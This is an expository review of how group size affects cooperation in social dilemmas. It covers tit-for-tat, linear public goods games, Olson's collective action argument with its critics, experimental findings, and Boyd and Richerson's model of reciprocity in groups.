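# Group size, reciprocity and individual influence in social dilemmas

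## From two players to many: the games and the question

In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate. A player cooperates by giving something up for the common benefit, and defects by keeping it while still taking whatever benefit the others provide. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of the psychological research, gives as one everyday example a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, when residents are supposed to leave their cars at home. One car adds very little to the smog, so each resident is better off driving, but if they all drive, they are all worse off than if they had all cycled or walked.

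Group size has been central to the subject at least since Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Two people who meet repeatedly can respond to each other's behaviour, as when I help you if you helped me. In a group of fifty, one person's response affects all forty-nine others, most of whom did nothing to deserve it. This has made theorists pessimistic about cooperation in large groups. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise a 1988 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson as showing that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

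### Two players and tit-for-tat

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a district attorney holds two accomplices separately and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. In a version with money, Ann and Ben can each pay 1 so that the other receives 3. If both pay, each is 2 better off. If neither pays, each gets 0. If only Ann pays, she loses 1 and Ben gains 3. Not paying always saves 1, so in a single round neither has a selfish reason to pay.

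Now suppose they play many rounds and Ann uses tit-for-tat, paying in the first round and then copying Ben's previous move. Ben pays in rounds one and two, withholds in round three, and pays again from round four on. His payoffs over the first five rounds are 2, 2, 3, −1 and 2. Withholding earned him 1 more in round three but 3 less in round four, when Ann copied it.

Ann's reply works so well because everything Ben gains from cooperation comes from Ann. When she withholds it, he loses the whole benefit for that round and no one else loses anything, and when she cooperates, only he gains. Her move also depends only on his, so he can't attribute it to another player's actions. Dawes called this "total reinforcement control", and he thought it set the two-player repeated game apart from nearly every dilemma that people worry about. He guessed that psychologists had published over 1,000 experiments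 on that game, and he left them all out of his review. He also cited 1967 work by Amnon Rapoport for a stronger point, that the repeated game isn't a dilemma at all if players can influence each other's later choices, because cooperating is then in each player's own interest.

That holds only if future rounds matter enough. Patience, written δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one, or equivalently the probability that there is a next round. If Ben withholds for good against tit-for-tat, he gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. If he pays every round, he gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9 this total is 20, so he should pay, but when δ is 0.2 it is only 2.5, so he should withhold.

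The uncertain ending also matters. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because no reply can follow. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming the game never ends and comparing average payoffs, which amounts to making the players as patient as possible.

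### The linear public goods game

The standard model for groups is the linear public goods game. Each of n players may pay c into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and then shared equally among all n players, including those who paid nothing. If j of a player's co-players cooperate, the player gets rc(j+1)/n − c by cooperating and rcj/n by defecting (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2018, *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*).

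Take five players, with r = 2 and c = 1. One contribution costs 1 and turns into 2, which the group splits into five shares of 0.4. The contributor gets one of those shares back and is 0.6 out of pocket, while the group as a whole is 1 richer. The payoffs for a single round are these:

| Co-players who contribute (j) | Payoff if you contribute | Payoff if you withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
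| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In every row, a player gets 0.6 more by withholding than by contributing. Yet each player gets 1 if all five contribute and 0 if all five defect. The share of 0.4 is the marginal return, r/n, which is what a player gets back from each unit it contributes. The dilemma requires r to be between 1 and n. If r were below 1, the group would lose by contributing, and if r were above n, each player would profit from its own contribution.

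With two players, the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben can each put 4 into a pool with r = 1.5. Each contribution becomes 6 and is split equally, so the contributor loses 1 and the other player gains 3, the same payoffs as before.

Dawes also reports a proof by Hamburger that a linear game of this sort has the same payoffs as a set of two-player prisoner's dilemmas in which each player plays all the others at once. In the five-player example, contributing is like paying 0.15 in each of four separate games to give each partner 0.4. A single round therefore has the same payoffs in both versions, but the pool limits how a player can respond to the others. Someone playing four separate games could withhold from one partner who cheated and keep paying the other three, while a contributor to a pool has to make the same move toward all four.

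### Replying to a group

A player using tit-for-tat copies the other player, but in a group there are several others to copy. Theorists have extended the rule to groups in two main ways.

A player using proportional tit-for-tat cooperates with probability j/(n − 1), the share of co-players who cooperated last round. In the group of five, a player who saw three of the four others contribute will contribute with probability 3/4. With one co-player, the share is either 0 or 1, so the rule becomes ordinary tit-for-tat.

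A player using a threshold strategy cooperates if and only if at least a given number of co-players cooperated in the last round. With a threshold of three, the player always contributes after seeing three others contribute and never does after seeing only two.

The difference shows up when somebody free-rides. Suppose all five have been contributing, for 1 each per round, and then one player stops for good while the other four stick to their rule:

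- Under proportional tit-for-tat, the free rider gets 1.6 in the first round. Each of the other four has now seen three contributors among four co-players, so each contributes with probability 3/4, and the free rider can expect 1.2. The round after that it is 0.9, and cooperation drains away.
- Under a threshold of three, nothing happens. Each of the four still sees three contributors, which is enough. The free rider collects 1.6 every round.
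- Under a threshold of four, the other four all stop at once. The free rider gets 1.6 a single time and 0 from then on.

The same act of free riding can therefore draw a fading response, no response or a total one, depending on a rule that the free rider didn't choose. When everyone contributes, each player is pivotal under the threshold of four, meaning that its single action decides whether the threshold is met, but no player is pivotal under the threshold of three. The total response also harms the other four players, who were still making 0.6 a round by contributing alongside one free rider and make nothing once they have all stopped.

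Hilbe and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had mostly worked with thresholds, and suggested that the proportional rule may be a more natural extension of tit-for-tat to groups because it is fair. In an endless game, a player who uses the proportional rule earns exactly the average payoff of its co-players, whatever they do, while a threshold gives no such guarantee. This is a good reason to call the rule fair, but it doesn't show that the rule gives anyone enough incentive to cooperate, since a player can match the group's average while everyone earns nothing.

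From here on, influence means how much one player's action or strategy changes what a co-player does, or what that co-player gains by cooperating. When Ann plays tit-for-tat, Ben's choice determines whether she pays or withholds in the next round. When the group of five plays proportional tit-for-tat, one player's choice changes each co-player's probability of contributing by 0.25.

### Players that learn

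The players so far have followed fixed rules, but many in the more recent literature learn. Two terms describe most of what matters about these learners.

A naive learner is an agent that learns by trial and error to increase its own reward, treating the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. In the five-player game, a naive learner that considers only the current round will learn to withhold, because withholding brings 0.6 more every time. Its method does not account for the possibility that its actions change how the others behave.

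Opponent shaping is choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how other agents learn. Suppose Ben is a naive learner who cares about later rounds. Ann is shaping him if she plays tit-for-tat because it will make paying the more rewarding habit for him, but not if she makes the same moves because tit-for-tat seems fair.

Dawes made this argument in 1980, without a model and already using the word "shape". He held that a player in the two-person game can try to shape the other's behaviour, that a player among three or four has a diluted version of that power, and that nobody in a larger group can shape a particular other person. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, later tested something close to this. They let one player keep a fixed strategy while the co-players adapted theirs over time, and found that the single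 player could do less to move a larger group towards cooperation, whichever strategy it used. This supports Dawes's claim that influence is diluted as groups grow, but it is weaker evidence about shaping in the full sense, because a player with a fixed strategy can't adjust to how the others are learning.

### What can weaken as a group grows

"Influence falls with group size" runs together at least three things that can weaken:

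- **A player's share of the benefit it creates.** In the public goods game this is the marginal return, r/n.
- **The force of its reply on each co-player.** This depends on how much a co-player loses when the player withholds, and on how closely the withholding follows from what that particular co-player did.
- **The visibility of its action.** Others can only answer what they can see.

Dawes made a similar distinction when he explained why two-player games are special. With two players, the harm from defecting falls on one person instead of spreading out, each player knows for certain what the other did, and each controls the other's rewards. But his point about harm concerns the effect on other players, whereas the share of the benefit concerns what the contributor gets back. This difference is hard to see in the linear public goods game because the contributor and each co-player receive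 the same amount, rc/n, from a contribution.

In another game in his review, each of five players can keep $8 or give it up so that each of the other four receives $3. If all give, each gets $12, and if all keep, each gets $8. A giver gets none of its own gift back in a group of any size, and each co-player still receives $3 from it, provided the rule stays the same when more players join. A larger group changes neither amount, but it still makes it harder for a player to direct a reply at one particular co-player.

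In the public goods game, the effect of group size on the marginal return depends on how r changes. If the group grows from five players to fifty and r stays at 2, the marginal return drops from 0.4 to 0.04. If r rises to 20, the marginal return stays at 0.4, and each co-player loses as much as before when one player withholds. But under proportional tit-for-tat, one player's defection lowers another's probability of contributing by 1/49 in the larger group, instead of 1/4.

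Visibility is also independent of group size. A contributor in the five-player game who ends the round with 0.6 can work out that three others contributed, but not which three. Proportional tit-for-tat and threshold strategies need only the count, so they work without names, but a player who wants to avoid or exclude defectors has to know who they are. Defecting in a group may be anonymous, as Dawes put it, but it doesn't have to be, even in a large group, since a public list of contributors works for fifty people as well as for five. Dawes describes a trial run of an eight-person experiment for real money in which the choices were public. The three defectors met so much hostility that they stayed behind until the cooperators had presumably gone home. That hostility was also a reply to defection, and it was directed only at the defectors, which no move inside the game could have been.

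Some cooperation doesn't depend on influence. In the main part of that experiment, participants played only once, so nobody could reward or punish anyone with a later move. Yet 31% cooperated in groups that couldn't talk beforehand, and 72% in groups that could. Conscience, norms and concern for others can produce some cooperation by themselves. Losing influence removes one reason to cooperate, though it may be the only reason a purely self-interested player has.

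The cut-offs in the literature are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the assumptions behind them. Boyd and Richerson's model puts the cut-off at about ten. In one set of simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, five strategies competed, and the generous ones were the most common only in groups of fewer than six. Players using generous strategies accept less than their co-players in order to keep cooperation going. Both figures depend on the payoffs, the strategies and the way successful strategies spread in each model.

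The question is which of three things weakens as a group grows (the marginal return, the force of a player's reply or the visibility of contributions), under what assumptions, and what reverses the effect. Each needs a separate answer because a remedy for one may not affect another. For example, publishing everyone's contributions does not change the marginal return. A larger r raises the marginal return, but a player who withholds in protest still harms everyone in the group equally.

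## The shrinking share of the benefit: Olson's argument and its tests

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, disputed a belief he found throughout the social sciences, that people with a common interest will act on it much as one person acts on his own interest. He argued that this doesn't follow even if every member of the group is rational and agrees with its aims. A member who contributes supplies the whole contribution but receives only a fraction of the gain from it. The rest goes to the other members, whether or not they contributed.

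The argument covers what Olson called collective goods, which a group can't feasibly withhold from some of its members once others have them. Law and order is a collective good for a country's citizens, and a tariff is one for the firms it protects. Olson pointed out that no major state in modern history had been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and everyone's great need for what a state provides.

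### Part of the gain for the whole cost

One of Olson's examples is a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Suppose a campaign costs 10,000 and would save the owners 60,000 in total. If four owners share the savings equally, each saves 15,000, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If twenty owners share them equally, each saves 3,000, so none of them would pay for the whole campaign alone.

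Olson wrote V for the gain to the group, C for the cost and F for the fraction of the gain that goes to a particular member. The member profits from providing the good alone if FV is greater than C, or F is greater than C/V. In the example C/V is 1/6, so an owner needs more than a sixth of the benefit. If the owners share the benefit equally, each gets enough only when there are five or fewer of them.

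Even a group that passes the test will usually buy too little. Suppose a second campaign would cost 10,000 and save the four owners 30,000 in total. Together they would be 20,000 better off, but each would save only 7,500, so nobody pays for it. A member stops buying when its share of the benefit from the next unit no longer covers that unit's cost. A member that receives a quarter of the benefit therefore stops once the group's gain from another unit has dropped to four times the cost, and one that receives a hundredth stops at a hundred times the cost.

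Unequal groups do better. If one of the twenty owners has half the property, that owner saves 30,000 from the first campaign and will pay for it alone, while the other nineteen get their savings without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he thought it could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. The large member can't easily negotiate a smaller share by threatening to cut its spending, because the cut would hurt it most.

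Olson modeled his argument on the competitive market. Every firm in an industry would like a higher price, and together the firms could get one by producing less. But a firm that cuts its output bears all of the lost sales, while its competitors share the benefit of the higher price. Ignoring production costs, a firm with a quarter of the market gains from a cut only if reducing the industry's output by 1% raises the price by at least 4%. For one of a thousand equal firms to gain, demand would have to be 250 times less responsive to price than in that case.

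### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by what a single member's contribution can do:

- In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to provide some of the good alone.
- In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but if one stops paying, others notice a difference in their own costs or benefits.
- In a latent group, no single contribution makes a perceptible difference to anyone else. Olson held that such a group will certainly not provide the good without coercion or some separate inducement.

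The shrinking share explains why an intermediate group isn't privileged, but not why it might succeed anyway. Olson explained that by the members' reactions to each other. If one member stops paying, the others' costs rise and they may stop too, which may leave the first member worse off than if it had kept paying. On whether the member would therefore keep paying, Olson wrote, "He might; or he might not," and he left the outcome indeterminate. In a latent group nobody has a reason to react, because one member's decision to stop paying doesn't noticeably affect anyone else. Olson's book therefore contains two arguments about size, one about each member's share of the benefit and one about the others' reactions. The second would apply even if the share never shrank.

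Whether members notice a contribution depends partly on what information they have, and Olson accepted that a group could publicize who had contributed and who hadn't. The economist Jerome Rothenberg, who had raised the point with him, thought groups could do a good deal to make contributions noticeable, but Olson knew of no practical case in which a group had done much beyond improving information. Publicity also doesn't increase the loss from one member's defection.

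Another critic suggested to Olson that a large organisation could hold a kind of vote, providing the good only if nearly everyone pledged to pay. Olson answered that a member has no reason to pledge unless their pledge decides the outcome. The organisation can make every pledge decisive by requiring all members to pledge, but then any member can hold out for a bribe. Because they all can, Olson expected the scheme to fail.

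Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, raised the more basic objection that if a large group is defined as one in which no contribution is noticeable, it is true by definition that contributions in large groups go unnoticed. Olson had seen this himself, and in a footnote he restated his position as an empirical hypothesis, that the goods large groups want cost more than the small fraction of the benefit any one member would get. This version could be false, and most of the later criticism is about it.

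Latent groups do sometimes organise, which Olson explained by saying that they offer members a separate benefit that they can withhold from people who don't pay. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), an article for an economics dictionary, gives a range of examples of these "selective incentives". Unions have often made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations collect dues out of the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies pay to farmers. Associations of doctors and lawyers provide journals, referrals and insurance. Olson wrote that the unemployed, who have no job to make conditional on membership and no workplace to picket, were organised nowhere. The review essay *Olson's Logic of Collective Action*, published fifty years after the book, also covers a by-product mechanism, in which a firm sells a private good and spends the profits on a public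 one.

A selective incentive works because an organisation can give a benefit to one person and refuse it to another, which a contributor to a common pool cannot do. Each member's share of the collective good remains as small as before.

### Where the number of members comes in

Olson's condition for a member to act alone was that the member's gain, FV, exceeds the cost, C. The number of members doesn't appear in this condition, so adding members can make a difference only if it reduces each member's gain or raises the cost.

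The twenty property owners above did worse than the four because the example kept the total saving at 60,000. A real tax rebate would normally save each owner the same amount no matter how many owners there were. If each of the twenty saved 15,000, the group would save 300,000. Each owner's fraction would be only a twentieth, but C/V would fall to a thirtieth, so any one of them would still pay for the campaign.

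Oliver and Marwell illustrated both cases from university life. In the first example, the members of a department share computer terminals, half of them want to work at any given time, and anyone who buys a terminal for $500 has to let everybody use it. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. One extra terminal improves the buyer's own access by a tenth in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one, so buying it is worthwhile only if the buyer values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one. The second example is a software licence that covers a whole computer and costs the same however many people use the software. Oliver and Marwell put their software in a public file because other people's use of it cost them nothing.

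Economists call this second property jointness of supply, meaning that the cost of a good doesn't depend on how many people enjoy it. An uncrowded bridge is the usual example. Olson distinguished "exclusive" goods, such as a higher price, where a firm that sells more leaves less for the others, from "inclusive" goods, such as favourable legislation, where newcomers take little or nothing away. He used the distinction to explain why firms want fewer competitors while lobbies want more members. He also wrote that most of the goods in his book had a large measure of jointness. Oliver and Marwell fairly complain that he never worked out how jointness affects his claim about group size.

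In the linear public goods game, the two cases correspond to holding r fixed and holding the marginal return r/n fixed. The table shows the costs and gains for the groups of five and fifty compared earlier, with contributions of 1.

| What stays the same as the group grows from 5 to 50 | Contributor's net cost | Gain to each co-player | Gain per player if everyone contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 0.6 rises to 0.96 | 0.4 falls to 0.04 | stays at 1 |
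| r/n = 0.4 | stays at 0.6 | stays at 0.4 | 1 rises to 19 |

Only the first row has Olson's shrinking share, and even there its effect is limited. The net cost of contributing is 1 − r/n, which stays below 1, so it rises mostly while the group is small. Going from fifty players to five hundred raises it only from 0.96 to 0.996. A selfish player who looks at a single round already withholds in the group of five, since the definition of the game rules out privileged groups. The shrinking share only changes how strong some other motive, such as conscience or the hope of reciprocation, would have to be to make contributing worthwhile.

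The number of contributors needed to profit together also depends on whether r or the marginal return is held fixed as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that a subgroup much smaller than the whole may gain by providing the good, even if everyone else rides free. In the linear game, k contributors each get back kr/n, so they profit if k is greater than n/r. With r fixed at 2, that takes three players out of five but twenty-six out of fifty. With the marginal return fixed at 0.4, it takes three in both groups.

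### Objections and what survives them

In a 1974 paper, one of the early criticisms that Oliver and Marwell list, John Chamberlin argued that members of a larger group may each give less while the group still ends up with more. Suppose each member has 12 units to divide between private use and a good that everybody enjoys in full, and each member's welfare is the amount they keep multiplied by the group's total contribution. If each takes the others' contributions as given, members give 4 each in a group of two, 2 in a group of five and 1 in a group of eleven, for totals of 8, 10 and 11. In all three groups, members would be best off if everyone gave 6, which would bring the totals to 12, 30 and 66.

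Olson claimed both that a larger group falls further short of the best level and that it is less likely to get even a minimal amount of the good. The example supports the first claim, since the group goes from two thirds of the best total to one sixth, but it contradicts the second because of what economists call an income effect. Members who get more of the good for free are better off, and they put part of that gain back into the good instead of cutting their contributions by the full amount. Olson mentioned income effects in a footnote, but his main argument leaves them out.

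Oliver and Marwell's own objection rests on differences between people. They imagined computer centres deciding whether to join an international network for a flat fee that one user has to pay. If one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money, a centre with ten users has about a 10% chance of including such a person, a centre with a hundred has about a 60% chance, and a centre with a thousand is practically certain to include one. They also calculated how many people it takes to buy a $125 program if willingness to pay averages $5. If everybody gives exactly $5, it takes twenty-five people in a group of any size. If willingness varies with a standard deviation of $1, the twenty most willing members can cover the price in a group of 100, the seventeen most willing in a group of 1,000, and the sixteen most willing in a group of 10,000.

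Oliver and Marwell thought their account fitted the evidence better than Olson's. They pointed to studies in which the size of the Black population was the best predictor of 1960s riots and the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of campus demonstrations. They fully accepted Olson's argument for goods whose cost rises with the number of people sharing them, but considered such goods rare. They also accepted that some goods are too expensive for anyone to provide, whatever the size of the group.

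Their calculation assumes that each person is willing to give a roughly fixed amount. But people may hold back if they expect someone else to contribute, and a larger group has more people to wait for. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game that models this, every player receives a good worth 1 if at least one of them gives up, say, 0.25. The game isn't a social dilemma in the sense used here, because a player who expects nobody else to volunteer does better by volunteering. The good has perfect jointness of supply, so each player's share of the benefit, the quantity in Olson's argument, doesn't shrink as the group grows.

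Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, review the result that both the proportion of volunteers and the chance that anybody volunteers fall as the group in this game grows. In equilibrium each player must be indifferent between losing 0.25 by volunteering and leaving it to the others, so the chance that all the others shirk has to be 0.25 whatever the group size. With two players, each volunteers 75% of the time and the good appears 94% of the time. With five players the figures are 29% and 82%, and with fifty they are about 3% and 76%. Large groups do worse here because each player's action is less likely to be decisive.

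Reversing the game's requirement changes the results. In what Peña and colleagues call the shirker's dilemma, the good is provided as long as no more than a fixed number of players shirk, so a larger group needs more volunteers. If the burden of volunteering is small enough, the game has two stable outcomes. In the better one, the proportion who volunteer rises towards 100% as the group grows, but each player's expected payoff falls because more of them bear that burden. The range of starting points from which a population reaches this outcome also shrinks towards zero, and everyone shirking remains stable at every group size.

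Peña and colleagues cite a 2001 model by Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray as one of the theoretical exceptions to the usual negative effect of group size. In the model, groups compete for a prize, and each extra hour of effort is a greater burden on a member than the hour before. Suppose the winning group splits a fixed prize equally, each hour of effort adds the same amount to a group's chances, and the burden on a member equals the square of the hours worked. If ten members would each work 10 hours, twenty members, with half as much at stake, would each work 5, so the total is 100 hours in both cases. If the burden equals the cube of the hours and the ten still work 10 hours each, the twenty would each work about 7, for a total of 141. Esteban and Ray found that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones whenever the burden rises at least as steeply as the square of the hours, even if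 the prize is a fixed sum that must be divided.

Olson's conclusion about the group then no longer follows, though his premise still holds. Each member has less to gain and does less, but many small efforts are less of a burden in total than a few large ones. This argument doesn't apply to the linear public goods game, in which the tenth unit a player contributes costs as much as the first.

### What people do in experiments

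The linear public goods game lets experimenters change the number of players and the marginal return separately. Mark Isaac and James Walker did this in 1988, using groups of four and ten and marginal returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Four players at 0.75 and ten players at 0.3 both have r = 3, so comparing them tests Olson's case of a fixed benefit shared among more people. The net cost of contributing 1 rose from 0.25 in the smaller group to 0.7 in the larger one, and contributions fell. When the marginal return stayed the same, Isaac and Walker found no such drop from having more players.

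Later experiments with larger groups mostly kept the marginal return fixed or close to it. Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) review the few that exist in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*. Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams reported in 1994 that average cooperation increased with group size when the marginal return was 0.3, but not when it was 0.75. One possible reason is that four players at 0.3 gain little by cooperating. If everyone contributes fully, each gets back only 1.2 per unit contributed, while each of forty players would get back 12. Diederich and colleagues also found a positive effect of group size among members of the general public, in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Contributions declined more slowly over the rounds in the larger groups, but the proportion of free riders was the same at every size.

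Barcelo and Capraro (2015) reported in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* that Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments also found a moderate positive effect of group size, significant at the 10% level. They noted that the earlier size experiments had used repeated games, where players' longer-term strategies may affect the result. They therefore ran two single-round games with American participants recruited online.

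In their public goods game, each player had 10 cents and the marginal return was 0.5. In groups of four, players contributed 3.9 cents on average, and 48% gave nothing. In groups of forty, the average was 6.9 cents, and 21% gave nothing. In the other game, a player could give up 10 cents to produce 30 cents for the others to share. The share of players who gave fell from 41% with one other player to 26% with ten others. Each condition had between 62 and 78 participants. The statistical evidence for the fall in the second game (p = 0.04) is much weaker than for the rise in the first (p = 0.0002).

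Neither game changes the contributor's share as the group grows, so the results neither refute nor support Olson's argument. In the public goods game, giving 10 cents costs 5 cents net in both group sizes. In the sharing game it costs the full 10 cents in both, because givers never get any of their own gift back. In the public goods game, a larger group does increase the benefit to others. A gift of 10 cents produces 15 cents for them in a group of four and $1.95 in a group of forty, so anyone with some concern for total welfare has more reason to give. In the sharing game the total stays at 30 cents, but each recipient in the larger group gets 3 cents instead of 30. Barcelo and Capraro concluded that the pure effect of more people is negative, and that it can be positive only if the benefits also grow or the costs fall. That is a reasonable reading of their own results, though it depends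 on comparing two players with eleven in a single experiment.

Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues came closer to Olson's condition, using large groups. They had a group of 100 and a group of 1,000 play online for 14 days, one round a day. They gave each player 10 points a round and held r at 10, so the marginal return was 0.1 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger. Average contributions were indistinguishable. But a player who contributed all 10 points had a net loss of 9 points in the group of 100 and 9.9 in the group of 1,000, so there was little difference to react to. The result fits the fact that the net loss levels off as groups get large, but it doesn't show whether a fall in the marginal return matters among ten people. They also ran each of these two conditions only once.

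In the same study, how players learned about each other's behaviour mattered more than the tenfold increase in group size. Players in groups of 100 who saw only the average contribution mostly gave middling amounts. Groups that saw how many people had given each amount had split by the sixth round into people giving everything and people giving nothing. In the group that saw only the average, 9% of players gave at least 80% of their points every day, compared with 21% and 15% in the two groups that saw only the full distribution.

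Many real goods stop improving after a certain number of contributions. A hospital that needs 50 litres of blood gains nothing from the fifty-first. In an earlier experiment with a good of this kind, Capraro and Barcelo had found the most cooperation in groups of fifteen, and less in smaller and larger ones. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, tested whether the group size that produces the most cooperation depends on where the benefit levels off. The same participants played in groups that shrank from 40 to 5 over eight fortnightly sessions, and they learned no results until the end. The benefit levelled off at ten contributors for some participants and at twenty for others.

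The point at which it levelled off made no difference, and the peak in the middle disappeared. Cooperation was higher in larger groups, with the odds of cooperating about 1.8 times as high in a group of forty as in a group of five. About half of the participants defected every time and nearly a tenth cooperated every time, so the effect came from the remaining 40%. However, the group sizes always came in the same descending order, so the design can't distinguish an effect of size from a decline in generosity over the four months.

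### How much of the size effect is a payoff effect

Olson's shrinking share is a payoff effect that occurs only when additional members dilute the benefit or add to the cost. Isaac and Walker's comparison of groups of four and ten players at the same r suggests that people respond to this effect when it is large. When the marginal return stays constant, experiments mostly find that larger groups contribute as much as small ones or more. This is also partly a payoff effect, but it works in the opposite direction from Olson's because each contribution helps more people.

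In the remaining cases, larger groups cooperate less even though the contributor's own cost and the total benefit stay the same. Barcelo and Capraro's sharing game is one such case, and it had only one round, so players could not reply to each other's choices. They also describe a 2012 experiment by Jelena Grujić and colleagues with a similar game over many rounds, in groups of two to five. Pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three cooperated about as much as groups of four or five. A gradually shrinking share would not produce a single drop between two players and three. If people were relying on replies, we would expect cooperation to drop at that point, because once there is a third player, a reply meant for one player also affects a bystander.

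## One reply to many players: Boyd and Richerson's model of reciprocity in groups

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each put 1 a round into a pool with r = 1.5, so every contribution gives each of them 0.5. One round, Ben keeps his money. If Ann withholds hers in the next round to punish him, Ben and Carla each lose 0.5, and Carla has seen Ann withhold. If Carla then withholds in response, Ben loses another 0.5, and Ann loses 0.5 for having tried to discipline him.

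Knowing that Ben was the one who withheld doesn't help Ann. *When is bigger better?* (Powers and Lehmann, 2016), a review of how group size affects the evolution of helping, describes models by Suzuki and Akiyama in which every player knows everyone's reputation. Helping still declines rapidly as groups grow in these models, because a player deciding whether to contribute can respond only to the reputation of the group as a whole.

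People who help each other in pairs can respond to each person individually, even in a large group, but they have to remember who did what. In an experiment that Powers and Lehmann cite, participants had to recall whether each of 15 group members had cooperated last time. They were wrong 24% of the time, roughly the error rate of someone who remembers half the group and guesses the rest. Players can avoid the memory problem by helping the next person they meet if the last one helped them. But then help must pass through a chain of other people before it returns, and a single defector can break the chain. The chance of getting anything back falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

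### Everyone pays for one lapse

In a pool, the damage to bystanders depends on the rule the others follow. In the group of five with r = 2, for example, each contribution gives every player 0.4. All five have been contributing, and four of them play proportional tit-for-tat. The fifth withholds once and then contributes in every later round. In the next round, each of the four contributes with probability 3/4, so expected total contributions fall by 1. The shortfall is 0.75 in the round after that, then about 0.56, and it continues to shrink by a quarter each round. Over time these shortfalls add up to 4.

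The pool therefore loses five contributions, the original one and four in replies. Each would have returned 0.4 to every player, so every player loses 2. The player who lapsed saves 1 by withholding, and each of the others saves an average of 1 by replying. If later rounds count as much as earlier ones, each of the five players ends up 1 worse off.

The same calculation works for any linear public goods game with contributions of 1. A single lapse under the proportional rule eventually lowers every player's total payoff by r − 1, including that of the player who lapsed. The rule looked fair earlier because its user always earns the average of its co-players' payoffs, but this property also means that the rule can't leave a defector worse off than the players the defector exploited.

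### How patient a contributor has to be

These losses arrive slowly, so whether they deter anyone depends on how patient the players are. The following calculation needs only the definitions of the game and the rule, but it isn't a published result.

Suppose all the other players use proportional tit-for-tat, and one player makes an extra contribution of 1. In the next round, the probability that each of its n − 1 co-players contributes rises by 1/(n − 1), so their replies add up to one contribution. In the round after that, each co-player responds to n − 1 others, of whom n − 2 replied in the previous round. The total response is therefore multiplied by q = (n − 2)/(n − 1) in that round and in every later one. A player with patience δ values this stream of replies at δ + qδ² + q²δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − qδ) contributions.

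Each contribution by someone else is worth r/n to the player, while its own contribution costs it 1 − r/n after it gets its share back. It therefore needs A = n/r − 1 contributions from others to make up for one of its own. Contributing pays if δ/(1 − qδ) is at least A, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ A/(1 + qA)

The comparison has the same result in every round, because the effect of an extra contribution doesn't depend on what anyone has done before. A selfish player should therefore contribute in every round if its patience is above this limit, and in none if it is below.

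| Players | Patience needed if r stays at 1.5 | Patience needed if r/n stays at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.25 |

If δ is the probability of another round, a patience of 0.33 corresponds to an average of 1.5 rounds, 0.94 to about 16, and 0.995 to nearly 200. With r fixed at 1.5, each extra member adds about two rounds to the time a group must expect to stay together. In the other column, large groups need slightly less patience than pairs.

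The difference comes entirely from the payoffs, since the players use the same rule in both columns. A player's n − 1 co-players together return one whole contribution in the next round, whatever the size of the group. Powers and Lehmann write that in a repeated public goods game a player's effect on others is diluted on the order of 1/n, which is correct for each co-player but not for their combined response. When r is fixed, the returned contribution is worth 0.75 to a player in a pair and only 0.015 in a group of a hundred. When the marginal return is fixed, it is worth 0.75 in both. The effect of a single move also lasts longer in a large group, because most of the players whom each member watches are replying to that same move.

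So reciprocity becomes harder in large groups if each member's share of the benefit shrinks, as Olson described, because each reply is then worth less. The proportional rule alone doesn't make it harder. However, a marginal return of 0.75 among a hundred players means that every unit contributed creates 75 units of benefit, which is plausible only for a good that many people can enjoy without leaving less for others.

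### A strict rule is stable but can't get started

All of this assumes that the other players already reply to what they see. Boyd and Richerson also wanted to know how such players could become common, and their 1988 model treats this as an evolutionary problem. Individuals from a large population meet in groups of n and play a public goods game many times. Some always defect, while the others contribute in the first round and then follow a threshold strategy. Whichever type earns more becomes more common in the next generation.

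A strategy is stable when common if a rare defector earns less than the strategy's users in a population made up almost entirely of them. Powers and Lehmann report that when groups form at random, only the strictest threshold, which requires all n − 1 co-players to have contributed, is stable in this sense. They credit the result to a 1987 paper by N. V. Joshi as well as to Boyd and Richerson. Under any more tolerant threshold, users keep contributing when their group contains a lone defector, like the free rider who collected 1.6 every round in the group of five.

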